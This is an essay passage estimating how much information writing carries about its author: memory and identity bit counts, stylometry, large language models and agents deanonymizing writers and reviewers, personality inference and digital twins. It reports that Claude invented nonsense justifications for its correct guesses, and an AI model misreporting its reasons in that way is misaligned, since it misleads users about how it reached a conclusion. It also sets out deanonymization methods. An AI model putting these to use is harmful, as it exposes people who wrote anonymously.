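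Philosophybear does show the working for memories. The psychologist Dan McAdams and colleagues asked young adults for ten critical memories on several occasions. On average, only 1.72 of the ten on a person's first list were also on the last. Biologists use this kind of overlap to count fish. If you mark ten fish, put them back, catch ten more and find that 1.72 of them have marks, then about 17% of the fish in the lake have marks, and the lake holds

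10 × 10 / 1.72 ≈ 58 fish

A standard correction for small samples lowers this to 44. Philosophybear then raises it to 500 to cover less central memories that people would still hate to lose. At 200 bits each, these come to 100,000 bits.

The fish method assumes that each memory is equally likely to come up. People have favorite stories, which makes the lists overlap more and the estimated total too low. As philosophybear points out, people also change their minds about what mattered in their lives, which has the opposite effect. The tenfold increase is a judgment that isn't based on data.

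Philosophybear calls 200 bits per memory generous. At one bit per character, 200 bits can encode about two sentences of English. That might be enough to record that the schoolteacher's brother fell through the ice on the mill pond when she was nine, and that she blamed herself. A reconstruction would have to fill in the cold and the sound of the ice breaking from what such accidents are usually like. The estimate holds only if general knowledge can supply most of a memory.

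### The difference from an average person

Gwern applies the same idea to the whole person. Someone who had already stored an average human brain could store a particular person by adding only the changes that turn the average into that person. If X is the person and G is everything known about people in general, the number of extra bits needed is H(X | G), which could be tiny compared with the 8,000 terabytes for a whole brain. A language model trained on millions of writers already has some of G.

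Storing only the differences from a reference works well for genomes. A whole genome takes 1 to 3 gigabytes to store, but one person's genome differs from a reference genome by only about 5 million small mutations and 2,500 larger changes. One method stores these differences in about 125 megabytes, and better methods might need only a few megabytes.

Those are measurements, but it is an assumption that descriptions of minds would compress in the same way. Geneticists can line up two genomes position by position and see where they differ. Nobody can do this with two people's synapses, and two people might hold the same belief through quite different connections. Listing every difference between their synapses might take almost as much space as describing one brain from scratch. Listing differences saves much space only if the exact connections don't matter, as long as the person thinks and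 acts the same way. Gwern openly assumes such a view, called patternism.

Some evidence suggests that the exact connections matter little. People who have had half of their brain removed or disconnected to treat epilepsy typically recover well, though sometimes with side effects. Gwern also compares the brain with AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human and probably takes up about 300 megabytes. If a brain held a petabyte (1,000 terabytes) and stored Go as efficiently, a champion's knowledge of the game would fill less than 0.00003% of it. These cases suggest that a brain has far more hardware than its abilities require, but they don't show how much two people with the same abilities differ.

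Gwern's other evidence is about how predictable people's traits are. Across thousands of traits in studies of twins, genetic differences account for about 50% of the variation on average, and the family environment that siblings share accounts for another 17%. This sounds like a large saving, but it is smaller in bits. For a trait that follows a bell curve, a predictor that explains a share R² of the variation supplies

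−½ log₂(1 − R²) bits

An R² of 0.5 corresponds to half a bit per trait. In practice, the common genetic variants that researchers can easily measure account for only about 15% of the variation, or 0.12 bits per trait. A good questionnaire might capture 90% of the variation in someone's true score, or about 1.7 bits, so most of the information about a trait would still have to come from the person.

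Gwern also argues that nearly everything about people is correlated with everything else. For example, men and women differ slightly in whether they think Lincoln was greater than Washington. But a correlation of 0.1 explains 1% of the variation and supplies 0.007 bits of information. Many weak clues can add up if each supplies something new, but they often overlap.

A short list of traits probably describes a good deal about a person, as Gwern says, and it takes little space. An IQ score to the nearest point carries about 6 bits. (Gwern gives 1.42 bits, but that comes from a formula that uses natural logarithms and ignores how finely the test measures.) Memories are harder, because nobody could work out from the schoolteacher's genome and personality that her brother drowned. Gwern replies that people forget most of their lives without becoming someone else, and that if a forgotten event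 did shape them, its effects will still show. If childhood abuse leaves someone unable to form romantic relationships, a reconstruction needs to include the inability but not the abuse. That may be true of forgotten events, but it doesn't help with the ones people remember and care about.

Philosophybear's million bits is a thousandth of Landauer's billion. The smaller figure could be right if nearly everything people remember is either common knowledge or unimportant to them, but neither essay measures how much of what people remember fits that description.

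### How much a person writes

Gwern imagines someone who types 100 words a minute for every waking moment of their life. They would produce about 2.8 billion words, or 22.4 gigabytes at 8 bytes per word. Gwern's essay converts this to 0.22 terabytes, but the correct figure is 0.022. The error doesn't affect Gwern's point, since both figures are tiny compared with 8,000 terabytes.

The 22.4-gigabyte figure is for uncompressed text. At six characters per word, including the space, and one bit per character, the same 2.8 billion words hold about 17 billion bits, or 2.1 gigabytes. That is 10 bits per waking second, the same rate as Zheng and Meister's typist.

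Nobody writes that much. The 168,000 typists in one study averaged 51 words a minute, and composing is usually slower than copying. Someone who wrote 500 words a day for 60 years would leave 11 million words, or about 66 million bits. Gwern estimates that a diary kept for ten minutes a day over the same period would take up less than 2 megabytes, or 16 million bits. If the schoolteacher's four hundred letters average 300 words, they total 120,000 words, or 720,000 bits.

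About 350,000 of Keats's words survive, which philosophybear says take over 6 million bits to encode. That is about 17 bits per word, enough to pick each word from a list of 131,072 as though all were equally likely. Philosophybear notes that the text would compress to much less. At one bit per character, it comes to

350,000 × 6 × 1 = 2.1 million bits

Keats's surviving work would hold 2.7 million bits at Cover and King's estimate of 1.3 bits per character, and 1.5 million at 0.73, the best recent figure for fiction. The higher figure may be closer, because his poems are probably harder to predict than ordinary fiction. Either way, the total is about two million bits, which is twice philosophybear's guess for what matters about a person, rather than six times.

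The table puts all of these on one scale, with amounts of writing in italics.

| What is counted | Bits |
|---|---|
| A spiking-network emulation of a brain | 64,000 trillion |
| The strength of every synapse | 500 trillion |
| The genome and a century of nonstop learning | 36 billion |
| *Typing for every waking moment of a lifetime* | 17 billion |
| Everything an adult has learned and remembers | 1 billion |
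| *500 words a day for 60 years* | 66 million |
| Knowledge of English | 12.5 million |
| *Keats's surviving words* | 2.1 million |
| What matters to identity (a guess) | 1 million |
| *The schoolteacher's letters* | 720,000 |
| Important personal memories (a guess) | 100,000 |

### How much of the writing is about the writer

The amounts of writing in the table are upper limits on how much the text could reveal about its author. The mutual information between a text and its author is the text's entropy minus the uncertainty about the text that would remain if you knew the author perfectly. This remaining uncertainty can't be negative, and it is usually large. Even the sister who had lived with the schoolteacher for thirty years wouldn't know whether the schoolteacher's next letter would call the leak in the chapel roof "dreadful" or "shocking".

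Repetition wastes more of the total. If the schoolteacher calls things "nonsense" forty times, the first few uses reveal a habit and the rest add little. Philosophybear similarly says that some facts about a writer show up repeatedly, while others might leave no trace in a trillion words.

A text can also mean more to its intended reader than to anyone else. Jiang points out that people who share a background can convey a great deal in a few words, because the words only have to update what both already know. If the schoolteacher wrote "you know what I think of Mr. Hale's speech", her sister would know what she meant. A program with only the letters might learn only that she had an opinion.

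Philosophybear is hopeful that whatever guides or troubles a person will still show in their writing. On this view, the more a trait drives someone's behavior, the easier it is to detect in their writing, and the more it matters to whether a reconstruction is really them. This is plausible for a quick temper or a strong faith, but some traces are ambiguous. If the schoolteacher never mentions her brother, she may still be grieving, or she may have stopped thinking about him years ago.

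### Predicting people from their friends

In *Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity*, Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell (2017) measured how much a person's own words help predict what they write next. They collected about 31 million public posts from 927 Twitter users and the 15 people each user mentioned most often. They left out retweets so that copied posts wouldn't make people look more predictable than they were.

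Their method looks for repeated runs of words. At each word in a person's posts, a program finds the shortest run starting there that the person has not written before. Someone who repeats themselves a lot will have long runs, because it takes more words to reach something new. If N is the number of words and Λᵢ is the length of the run starting at word i, the entropy per word is approximately

h = N log₂ N / Σ Λᵢ

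To measure how much a friend's posts reveal, the program looks for the runs in the friend's earlier posts instead. Bagrow's group then converted the entropies into an upper limit on how often any method using only those earlier posts could guess the next word correctly.

People's own posts gave about 6.6 bits per word and an average ceiling of 53%. Posts from eight or nine friends did as well as the person's own. Extending the trends to an unlimited number of contacts gave these ceilings:

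| Earlier posts used | Ceiling on correct guesses |
|---|---|
| Strangers' | 51.2% |
| Friends' | 60.8% |
| Friends' and the person's own | 64.0% |

Bagrow's group concluded that a platform could predict someone who had never joined with 95% of the possible accuracy, using only their friends' posts. This is a real privacy concern, but most of that accuracy doesn't depend on friendship. Strangers' posts alone reach 80% of the same limit, because everyone uses common words and phrases and talks about the same news. Friends' posts add 9.6 percentage points of accuracy over strangers' posts, and the person's own posts add only 3.2 more.

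With the users' average vocabulary of about 5,000 words, these percentages correspond to roughly 7.0 bits of uncertainty per word when predicting from strangers' posts, 5.8 from friends' posts, and 5.4 from friends' posts and the person's own past posts together. Friends' posts therefore reduce the uncertainty by about 1.2 bits per word, and the person's own past posts reduce it by another 0.4. The average account had about 2,200 posts of around ten words each, so 0.4 bits per word comes to about 9,000 bits per account.

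That figure counts the same habit every time it helps, so a favorite phrase can save bits hundreds of times, and the total is not a count of facts about the person. Some of the saving comes from whatever the person was talking about that day. When Bagrow's group ignored everything a user had written in the previous four hours, the ceiling from the user's own posts fell by 1.4%. But a user's own older posts remained useful for longer than friends' older posts, as you would expect if people have lasting interests and habits.

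The method can also miss ideas repeated in different words, since it detects only exact repetitions. If a user wrote "taxes are too high" one week and "the government takes half my pay" the next, the method would treat the two statements as unrelated. A language model could detect that they express the same view. Giving the model the schoolteacher's other letters would help it predict a new one, but some of that improvement would come from any English letters of 1890. A fair test would therefore compare the improvement from her letters with the improvement from the same amount of writing by other people of her time, place and occupation, after removing names, addresses and repeated news.

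### What the counts rule out

A person can't write enough to specify their brain connection by connection. Someone who typed through every waking moment of their life would produce only about a thirty-thousandth of the bits needed to describe the strengths of their synapses. An ordinary writer can't record everything they remember either. Writing 500 words a day for 60 years would produce less than a tenth of the billion bits that Landauer estimated a person remembers, so a program would have to supply more than nine tenths from what people have in common.

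If philosophybear's figure of a million bits is right, the schoolteacher's letters are too short to hold them all, even if every bit were about her. Keats's writing is long enough, at 2.1 million bits, but about half of those would have to be distinct information about him. The Twitter results suggest a much smaller share. Friends' posts and the person's own posts together saved about 23% of the bits that strangers' posts left unexplained, and the person's own posts saved only 6% beyond what friends' posts could supply. The same shares of Keats's bits would be about 480,000 and 125,000. These numbers are only illustrations, because poems and letters are very different from tweets and a better method might find more. They suggest that a million bits about Keats are unlikely to come from his words alone, though letters from his friends and other records could supply some of the rest.

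Answering a particular question about a person takes far fewer bits. If nine in ten of the schoolteacher's contemporaries opposed votes for women, finding out where one of them stood takes less than half a bit on average. A thousand questions like that would take fewer than 500 bits, and her letters hold more than a thousand times as many. The letters are therefore long enough for predicting many of her opinions, provided that what she wrote bears on them.

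## What does recognising an author reveal about that author?

Picking one person out of the world's eight billion takes about 33 bits, because 2³³ is roughly 8.6 billion. At one bit per character, a 125-word passage holds more than twenty times that. If about a million bits matter to who someone is, as philosophybear guesses, a program could recognize an author with about a thirty-thousandth of the information needed to rebuild that author.

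### How weak clues add up

These bits can come from many small habits. The blogger dynomight, in *Pseudpocalypse*, imagines that everyone receives a random string of ones and zeros at birth, and that each word they write has some chance of revealing one digit. A digit stands for a habit, such as whether you put spaces around dashes. Half of all other people share any given digit, so each one revealed halves the number of suspects. If you have revealed K digits and there are N other people, the chance that at least one of them matches you on every digit is

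1 − (1 − 2⁻ᴷ)ᴺ

Dynomight takes N to be 490 million, for the English-speaking countries. Five digits leave about 15 million other people who match, and 29 leave about one. With 39, the chance that anyone else matches is below one in a thousand, so someone who finds 39 matching digits in two accounts can be nearly certain that one person writes both, without looking at anybody else's writing.

Real habits are less tidy, since some are common and most show only occasionally. The weight of a clue depends on how much more likely it is if the schoolteacher wrote the letter than if someone else did. If she uses "upon" four times as often as her contemporaries, each "upon" adds log₂ 4, or 2 bits, of evidence that she wrote it. Clues that point away from her subtract bits, and the bits can be summed as long as the clues are independent. Dynomight shows that this sum, averaged over writers and texts,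 is the mutual information between a text and its author.

Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace applied this kind of reasoning in 1964 to the Federalist papers, a set of essays arguing for the US constitution. They compared 48 papers by Alexander Hamilton with 50 by James Madison, and found that Madison used "by" more often than Hamilton, who used "to" more often. They preferred such filler words because how often a writer uses a word like "war" depends mostly on the subject. They concluded that Madison wrote all 12 disputed papers.

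Dynomight also estimates how many bits of identifying information a writer could leak, and admits to making up many of the numbers. Dynomight assigns 17 bits to demographic facts such as age and occupation, 39 to personality, and one to each of fifty writing habits, for a total of 106. The first two figures are discounted for overlap, because facts that tend to go together add less information than independent ones. Dynomight then supposes that 4,500 words would let a good guesser recover 60% of the demographic bits, 70% of the personality bits and 80% of the habits. On these assumptions, a writer leaks 29 bits after 1,071 words, and the 33 bits needed to identify one person in the whole world after about 1,250.

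Of those first 29 bits, about 16 come from habits, 10 from personality and 3 from demographics. This split is only as reliable as the guesses behind it, but it shows how someone could be identified while most of their personality stayed hidden.

If a text carries I bits about its author's style on average, the chance of picking the author out of N random people is at most (I + 1)/log₂ N. With 10 bits and eight billion people, that limit is about one in three. But an average above log₂ N bits doesn't guarantee recognition, because a few very distinctive people might account for most of it.

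### Software that matches authors

*Learning Universal Authorship Representations* (Rivera Soto, Miano and colleagues, 2021) introduced a program, now known as LUAR, that turns a bundle of someone's writing into 512 numbers. Training on pairs of bundles from many authors adjusted the program to give similar numbers to two bundles by the same author and dissimilar numbers to bundles by different authors. The largest version was trained on writing by a million Reddit users. The researchers then tested the program on people whose writing it had never seen, ranking candidate authors by how similar their numbers were to those of a new bundle.

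The right Reddit user was among the top eight candidates 66% of the time. Philosophybear says there were 100,000 candidates, so a correct top-eight list narrows the field by a factor of 12,500, which takes 13.6 bits of information. Versions trained on other kinds of text scored 83% for Amazon reviews, with 35,000 candidates, and 51% for fan fiction, with about 16,000.

The ability to recognise authors often failed to carry over from one kind of text to another. The version trained on Amazon reviews found the right Reddit user only 24% of the time, and the version trained on fan fiction did so 12% of the time. Some of what they had learned was evidently about reviews or stories rather than people. The version trained on Reddit did better on other kinds of text, finding the right author 69% of the time on Amazon and 42% on fan fiction. Rivera Soto and colleagues attribute this partly to the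 number of Reddit authors and partly to the range of subjects they write about.

It is often hard to tell whether a method has recognised an author's style or only their usual topics. A simple method that only compares which words people use found the right Amazon reviewer 32% of the time, presumably because people tend to review related products, such as fishing rods and reels. On Reddit, it found the right user 10% of the time. According to *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* (2023), completely separating style from topic may be impossible.

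More text makes an author much easier to recognise. *PersonalBench* (2026) tested LUAR on pairs of blog posts and scored it by AUC, which here is the chance that LUAR rates a pair by the same person as more alike than a pair by two different people. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. LUAR scored 0.76 with single posts and 0.96 when it could combine five.

### Naming a writer from memory

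LUAR needs writing samples from every candidate, but a large language model can sometimes name a writer without being given any, because its training data already includes text by a great many authors. In 2024, *Language Models Model Us* mentioned that an early form of GPT-4 had named Gwern, with 92% confidence, from a 300-word comment.

In April 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* that Claude Opus 4.7 had named her from the first 125 words of an unpublished column about a Ukrainian television comedy. ChatGPT guessed Matt Yglesias and Gemini guessed Scott Alexander, who are both better known than Piper. Claude also named her from a school progress report, a film review, about 500 words of a fantasy novel and a college application essay written 15 years earlier. Piper had turned off the memory feature, and she got the same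 result for the column on a friend's computer.

Marginal Revolution's *Will AI end anonymity?* (2026) quotes the columnist Megan McArdle on a similar test. To identify her, Claude needed 1,441 words of an old piece of fiction and 1,132 words of an unpublished science fiction novel, but as few as 124 words of the eulogy for her mother, even though she had removed some of the most specific details. In 2023, Jeff Kaufman unmasked users of a small forum with custom code and a copy of their posts. In *Automated Deanonymization is Here* (jefftk, 2026), he writes that the same job now requires only asking a chatbot who wrote something.

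Piper says Claude's reasons were often nonsense. It claimed that people in the effective altruism movement famously love the film she had reviewed, which she doubts. She thinks the model picks up tics in the prose and then invents deductions to explain its guess. If so, it can recognize her without being able to say what is distinctive about her.

Stories like these make a poor sample, because a writer whom Claude fails to recognize has much less to write about. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) provides a proper count. One of its authors, Hal Daumé III, had been a program chair of ICML, a major machine-learning conference, in 2020. This gave the group access to 15,136 reviews by 3,342 anonymous reviewers, none of which had ever been public. They gave each review to five models and asked who wrote it, with no web search and no list of candidates.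 The Chinese technology writer 一水 (2026), in *审稿人匿名的时代结束了！Claude一句话就能找出谁是谁*, reports the results:

| Model | Developer | Reviews with the right name |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 55.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 48.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 37.7% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | 22.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 5.4% |

Fable 5.2 also correctly attributed 56% of 398 private reviews from other conferences, and 68% of the longer ones. These results rule out luck and selective reporting as explanations for Piper's experience.

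Models that identify a paper's reviewer may be using subject matter as well as style. Conferences usually send papers to people who work on the same subject, so a paper on a narrow technique may have only a few dozen plausible reviewers. Picking one of 50 takes under 6 bits of information. A reviewer may also complain that the paper overlooks a line of work that is quite often the reviewer's own.

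### Famous writers and private ones

Piper also tried passages by friends who publish little or nothing under their own names, and Claude couldn't tell who wrote them. Given one friend's messages from a private chat group, it guessed Piper and another member of the group. People who spend time together pick up each other's phrases, so the model had identified the right group of friends and named the members whose writing it could recognise.

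Mills, in *Anonymity Is Fine If You're Not Famous*, takes this as evidence that Claude attributes people's writing to the best-known writer in their niche. Mills has blogged under a real name for over ten years, but Claude couldn't identify Mills from a complete published post, even though the text accidentally included the blog's name. A reader with hundreds of pages of technical writing online reported that Claude was hopeless at recognising their travel writing.

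Much of the difference is explained by how much information a model needs to identify the author and how much it can get from the text. If it assumes an essay is probably by one of 10,000 well-known essayists, it needs only about 13 bits to choose among them, which is probably why 125 words can be enough to identify Piper. If the model has barely read the true author, it doesn't know which habits to look for, and further clues won't help. The ICML study fits this too, since models did better with writers they were more familiar with, and academic reviewers have usually published papers under their own names.

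Private people can still be identified if they reveal facts about themselves online. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested this on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had publicly linked their accounts to their professional profiles. After the group removed names and links, a language model with web access correctly identified 226 of them, or 67%. When it offered a name, it was right 90% of the time. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

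In a larger test, the group tried to match 987 professional profiles to the same people's accounts among some 89,000. Their system found 45% of them, with 99% of its guesses correct. An older statistical method found 0.1%. In another test, the group split the comments of 5,000 Reddit users into two periods a year apart and used the system to match each user's two sets of comments among 10,000 candidates. At the same accuracy, it matched about a third, so something about these people's interests, circumstances or habits must have lasted.

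Opinions on films identified people much less well. The group took 9,781 people who discussed films in two sets of Reddit forums and reduced their comments to reviews of particular films. The system could match only 2.8% of them at 99% accuracy. At 90% accuracy, it matched 3% of those who had mentioned one film in both places and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more. Most people had mentioned only one or two, so these results don't fairly compare taste with biography. Still, someone's employer, university and city will usually identify them faster than their views on a dozen films, though the views reveal more about how they think.

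Lermen and colleagues point out that people who link their accounts to their real names may be careless about anonymity in other ways, so the success rates are probably higher than they would be for people trying to hide. The models may also have seen some of the forum posts in training.

### The fingerprint objection

Philosophybear objects that identifying an author may not reveal much about them, just as a fingerprint can single out one person from everyone else alive without revealing anything about their character. Lermen's group cite similar findings about other data. Postcode, date of birth and sex are enough to single out 87% of Americans, and four records of where a phone was and when are enough to single out 95% of phone users. Data such as a postcode and date of birth can therefore help identify someone without being a partial copy of their mind.

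Writing could work the same way. Dynomight suggests that anonymous authors could ask a language model to rewrite their text and remove its quirks. If someone did this to the schoolteacher's letters, her "upon"s and odd spellings would disappear, along with most of the evidence that a program like LUAR relies on. Her opinions about temperance and her grief for her brother would still be there. So the signs that identify a writer can largely be separated from the writer's beliefs.

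Recognising an author can still lead indirectly to knowledge of that person, but only if they left other writing. If Claude recognises Piper, it can draw on what it has learned from hundreds of her articles, and it may then predict her views on a new subject quite well. If a program recognises the schoolteacher's hand in an unsigned letter, historians can add that letter to the four hundred.

This makes it easy to get misleading results from research on personality. Philosophybear describes an unnamed 2025 study that trained a program on some people's comments and tested it on other comments by the same people. Such a program can recognize the author and repeat that person's personality score from the training data, without learning anything about how personality shows in prose. A fair test has to use people whose comments were not in the training data.

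### The personalities of dead authors

Philosophybear tried to answer the fingerprint objection with such a test. If the 512 numbers that LUAR uses to recognize people also predict their traits, the numbers must contain more than a fingerprint. The sample was 199 English authors born between 1830 and 1880. For most of them, philosophybear drew 15 passages from each of 12 books, totalling almost 20,000 words per author. Philosophybear combined LUAR's numbers with 384 more from a program that represents subject matter and meaning, then trained a statistical model on nine tenths of the authors to predict personality from all these numbers, tested it on the rest, and repeated the process until every author had been in the test group.

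The personality scores followed the HEXACO system, which has six main traits: honesty-humility, emotionality, extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness to experience. Each divides into four narrower traits, such as modesty or patience. The writing predicted 42% of the variation between authors for the typical narrow trait (a correlation of about 0.65) and 68% for emotionality as a whole (a correlation of 0.82). These figures include a correction for measurement noise that philosophybear later decided was too generous for most traits.

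These numbers are much less impressive than they would be if psychologists had tested the authors. Instead, philosophybear asked Claude Opus 4.8, which was trained on their books, to rate each author. Suppose Claude rated a novelist as emotional because her novels are full of weeping. Another program could then predict that rating from the same novels, and the two would agree perfectly even if she had been calm in private life. Claude's ratings hardly changed when philosophybear repeated them, but ratings based on a stereotype could be just as consistent.

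Biographers can't fully solve this problem, because they have read the books too. Philosophybear mentions a public database where people label H. G. Wells and Bram Stoker as introverts, apparently because their books dwell on inner life, although the biographies show otherwise. Claude avoided that mistake. But it rated the novelist Eden Phillpotts slightly above average for honesty and humility, perhaps because the allegation that he abused his daughter came out after biographers had settled on their view of him.

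Philosophybear admits to doubting the 68% figure and ran a small check. When Claude had to give reasons for its ratings, it referred to the author's prose much more often for emotionality than for honesty-humility. Emotionality ratings were also almost a quarter less predictable from the writing when Claude gave reasons, while honesty-humility ratings were just as predictable as before. You would expect this if thinking about the author's life made Claude rely less on the stereotype.

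Genre also complicates the results, because ghost stories and sermons use different words, and readers may assume different things about the characters of the people who write them. When philosophybear roughly controlled for genre, the results weakened but mostly held. It is hard to know how much to control for, since choosing to write ghost stories may itself reflect personality. An attempt to find personality types in Reddit comments gave weak results. Philosophybear blames short comments, half of which had 21 words or fewer, and poor labels, which were users' self-reported Myers–Briggs types.

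Even if we take the 42% at face value, it supplies only about 0.4 bits of information, by the formula for a trait that follows a bell curve. All 24 narrow traits together would supply under 10 bits, and less in practice because they overlap. That information is more interesting than a fondness for the word "upon", but it would fit many thousands of people.

### Telling groups apart

Philosophybear's Reddit experiments avoid the problem of who does the rating, because they predict something people did. They tested whether LUAR's numbers, computed only from what someone had written in other forums, could be used to predict which forum that person belonged to. Philosophybear usually took about 300 people from each forum, trained a simple classifier on four fifths of them and tested it on the rest. The scores are again AUCs, which here give the chance that the classifier ranks a random member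 of one group above a random member of the other.

| Forums compared | AUC |
|---|---|
| Socialism and casual conversation | 0.88 |
| Socialism and conservatism | 0.85 |
| Obsessive-compulsive disorder and casual conversation | 0.85 |
| Kidney or bone marrow donors and casual conversation | 0.83 |
| Coffee and tea | 0.76 |
| Obsessive-compulsive disorder and depression | 0.70 |
| People raised by narcissists and people unburdening themselves | 0.64 |
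| Kidney donors and bone marrow donors | 0.57 |
| Sydney and Melbourne | 0.54 |

When comparing socialists with casual talkers, philosophybear left out everything they had written in political forums. For kidney donors, philosophybear left out medical forums as well. So kidney donors' writing seems to differ from other people's even when they are discussing something else. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that LUAR's numbers only identify an author, since the numbers also group authors by politics.

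It is less clear what the classifier is detecting. Socialists on Reddit may be younger, more educated or more often American than the people they were compared with, and the classifier could be detecting any of these differences. Philosophybear doubts that demographics explain everything but can't rule it out. The score for coffee and tea is higher than the score for obsessive-compulsive disorder and depression, though few people would say that a preference for tea goes deeper than a mental illness. That score is probably high in large part because the classifier can detect which writers are British.

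A program can recognize someone from their writing without being able to tell which city they live in. LUAR's numbers can narrow 100,000 people down to eight, but they barely distinguish Sydney from Melbourne. The cities are similar, and many of their residents could presumably move from one to the other without changing how they write.

Equal groups also make the task look easier than it would be in practice. Suppose one user in fifty belongs to a group, the classifier's AUC for that group is 0.85, and the scores of members and non-members follow bell curves of the same width. A cutoff that catches half the members will also catch 7% of non-members. Out of 1,000 users, it flags 10 members and about 70 others, so only one in eight flagged users belongs to the group. As philosophybear warns, an employer or a police force might act on such odds anyway.

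Converting the AUCs to bits leads to a similar conclusion. With equal groups and the same bell curves, an AUC of 0.85 provides about 0.3 of the one bit needed to identify someone's group. The score for Sydney and Melbourne provides less than a hundredth of a bit. One of philosophybear's readers added that people change, so someone who posted for months about their depression four years ago may have recovered but would still have the same label.

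### Traits as others see them

People can check a language model's guesses about living authors more directly. *Language Models Model Us* gave GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, about 300 words from each of several hundred dating profiles from 2012. The model guessed the writer's sex correctly 86% of the time, compared with about 50% for always giving the most common answer. It scored 82% on ethnicity, compared with 60% for that baseline, and 79% on whether the writer had a college education, compared with 56%. Removing profiles with words that gave away the writer's sex hardly changed the results.

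On sexual orientation the model scored 67%, while always guessing "straight" would have scored 93%. The model had failed to account for how common each answer was. It did pick up something, because once the researchers corrected for this, its probabilities were better than that simple rule's. A model could easily make the same mistake with the schoolteacher. It might notice a few independent-minded remarks and conclude that she supported votes for women, when most women who made such remarks in 1890 did not.

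Later systems are better at collecting such facts. Lermen's group cite 2025 work by Du and colleagues, in which language-model agents working together extracted personal attributes from pseudonymous accounts with 85 to 92% accuracy. These attributes are easier to find than personality traits because people often state them outright, or nearly so.

Philosophybear cites a 2022 meta-analysis by Koutsoumpis and colleagues of personality predictions made by LIWC, a program that counts words in categories such as anger or family. LIWC predicted other people's ratings of someone's personality much better than it predicted the person's own ratings. This makes sense because acquaintances and LIWC both rely on outward behavior, while people rating themselves also know their private feelings, such as dreading a party they attended. The finding also makes the results for dead authors less surprising,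 because Claude's ratings are an outsider's view too.

The Facebook posts in the work that Gwern cites predicted personality with correlations of 0.30 to 0.41. Hofmann, Jansen and colleagues (2024) report a higher correlation for openness to experience, about 0.59, in *Individual Text Corpora Predict Openness, Interests, Knowledge and Level of Education*. They used the Google search histories of 214 people to collect around 5 million words of web pages per person, and predicted 35% of the variation in openness. But they tested the final model on only 35 people, so the true share could easily be anywhere from 10 to 60%. The participants also hadn't written the pages, so if the result holds up, what people look for may reveal their curiosity better than what they post.

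It isn't obvious whether self-ratings or other people's ratings are the better target for a reconstruction. The schoolteacher's neighbors might all have called her calm while she lay awake every night. A program that described her as calm would match her reputation but leave out something she would have thought important. But people are often wrong about themselves, and friends may be better judges of whether someone is generous or quarrelsome.

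Either way, a trait is a long way from an opinion. Suppose the letters let a program estimate the schoolteacher's openness with a correlation of 0.65, as in philosophybear's more hopeful results, and that openness had a correlation of 0.3 with support for votes for women in her day. If openness is the only link between her letters and her view, the correlation between the program's estimate and her view is

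0.65 × 0.3 ≈ 0.2

This explains 4% of the variation and supplies about 0.03 bits of information. Her remarks about a married woman's right to keep her own wages would probably supply far more.

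## Can a model with a record of one person predict that person's answers?

Researchers can also test opinions directly, without assessing personality. They give a language model a record of one person, ask it to answer questions as that person would, and compare its answers with the person's own. They call a model set up this way a digital twin.

Building such a model is usually simple. Researchers put the person's record in the prompt, the text given to a model before it replies, along with a few questions and an instruction to answer as that person. This doesn't change the model's internal numbers, so the same model can stand in for a thousand people with a thousand different prompts. Some researchers also fine-tune the model, or train it further, on other people's records and answers.

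### People disagree with themselves

People's own answers vary from day to day, which makes a twin harder to score. Researchers therefore ask people the same questions again later and count how often they repeat their first answers. They usually judge the twin's accuracy against this test–retest consistency. A twin that matches 70% of someone's answers has done well if the person repeats only 80% of them, and less well if the person repeats 99%.

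Researchers often divide the first number by the second, which gives 70/80, or 88%. This ratio can make a poor predictor look good. If 60% of people choose the most common answer to a typical question, a program that always gives that answer scores 60/80, or 75%, without using any information about the person whose answers it predicts.

Consistency is also not quite a ceiling, though people often call it one. Suppose someone leans toward "yes" on some question and says so nine times in ten. Two of their answers will agree with probability

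0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

If 90% of the answers are "yes", a program that always predicts "yes" will be right 90% of the time. So even a digital twin that predicts people's answers as accurately as they repeat them may be missing some of their settled views.

### Two hours of talk

In the best-known test, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built twins of 1,052 American adults (*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*). Each person first talked for about two hours with an AI interviewer. It followed a script of 99 questions that other researchers had written for the American Voices Project, and added about 80 follow-up questions of its own. The script begins by asking for the person's life story and goes on to family, health, money, religion, race and politics. Participants spoke an average of about 6,500 words.

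They then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans' attitudes and circumstances, took a personality test, and played five games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

The 2024 version of the study used OpenAI's GPT-4o. Its abstract, which The Living Library reproduces, says the twins matched people's survey answers 85% as accurately as people matched their own. The latest version uses Claude Opus 5.5 and leaves out 27 survey questions that nearly repeated the interview script, such as whether your mother worked for pay while you were growing up. On the other 150 questions, the results were:

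| What the prediction was based on | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer | 59.3% |
| A paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% |
| Age, sex, race, party and ideology | 60.4% |
| Other survey and personality answers | 69.3% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and the other answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

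Always giving the most common answer reaches 75% of people's own consistency, and the interview twins reach 87%. The share of the remaining gap that the twins close is more informative. The gap between the most common answer and people's own consistency is 20 percentage points. Twins given the interview closed half of it, and twins given both the interview and other answers closed two thirds.

Demographic facts and the paragraphs people wrote about themselves barely helped the models predict those people's answers. In one such paragraph, a 20-year-old New Yorker mentions liking sports, nature, travel, restaurants and family. This is presumably true, but it would also fit many other 20-year-olds.

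To find out what the interviews contributed, Park and colleagues had Claude search 200 transcripts for the participants' survey answers. Claude found that 10.5% of the answers were stated outright and another 31% could be inferred. For example, someone who had been on disability for 17 years was unlikely to have a supervisor at work, and someone who had moved to a credit union out of distrust probably had little confidence in banks. The interview twins still outperformed the demographic ones by about 5 percentage points on the remaining answers.

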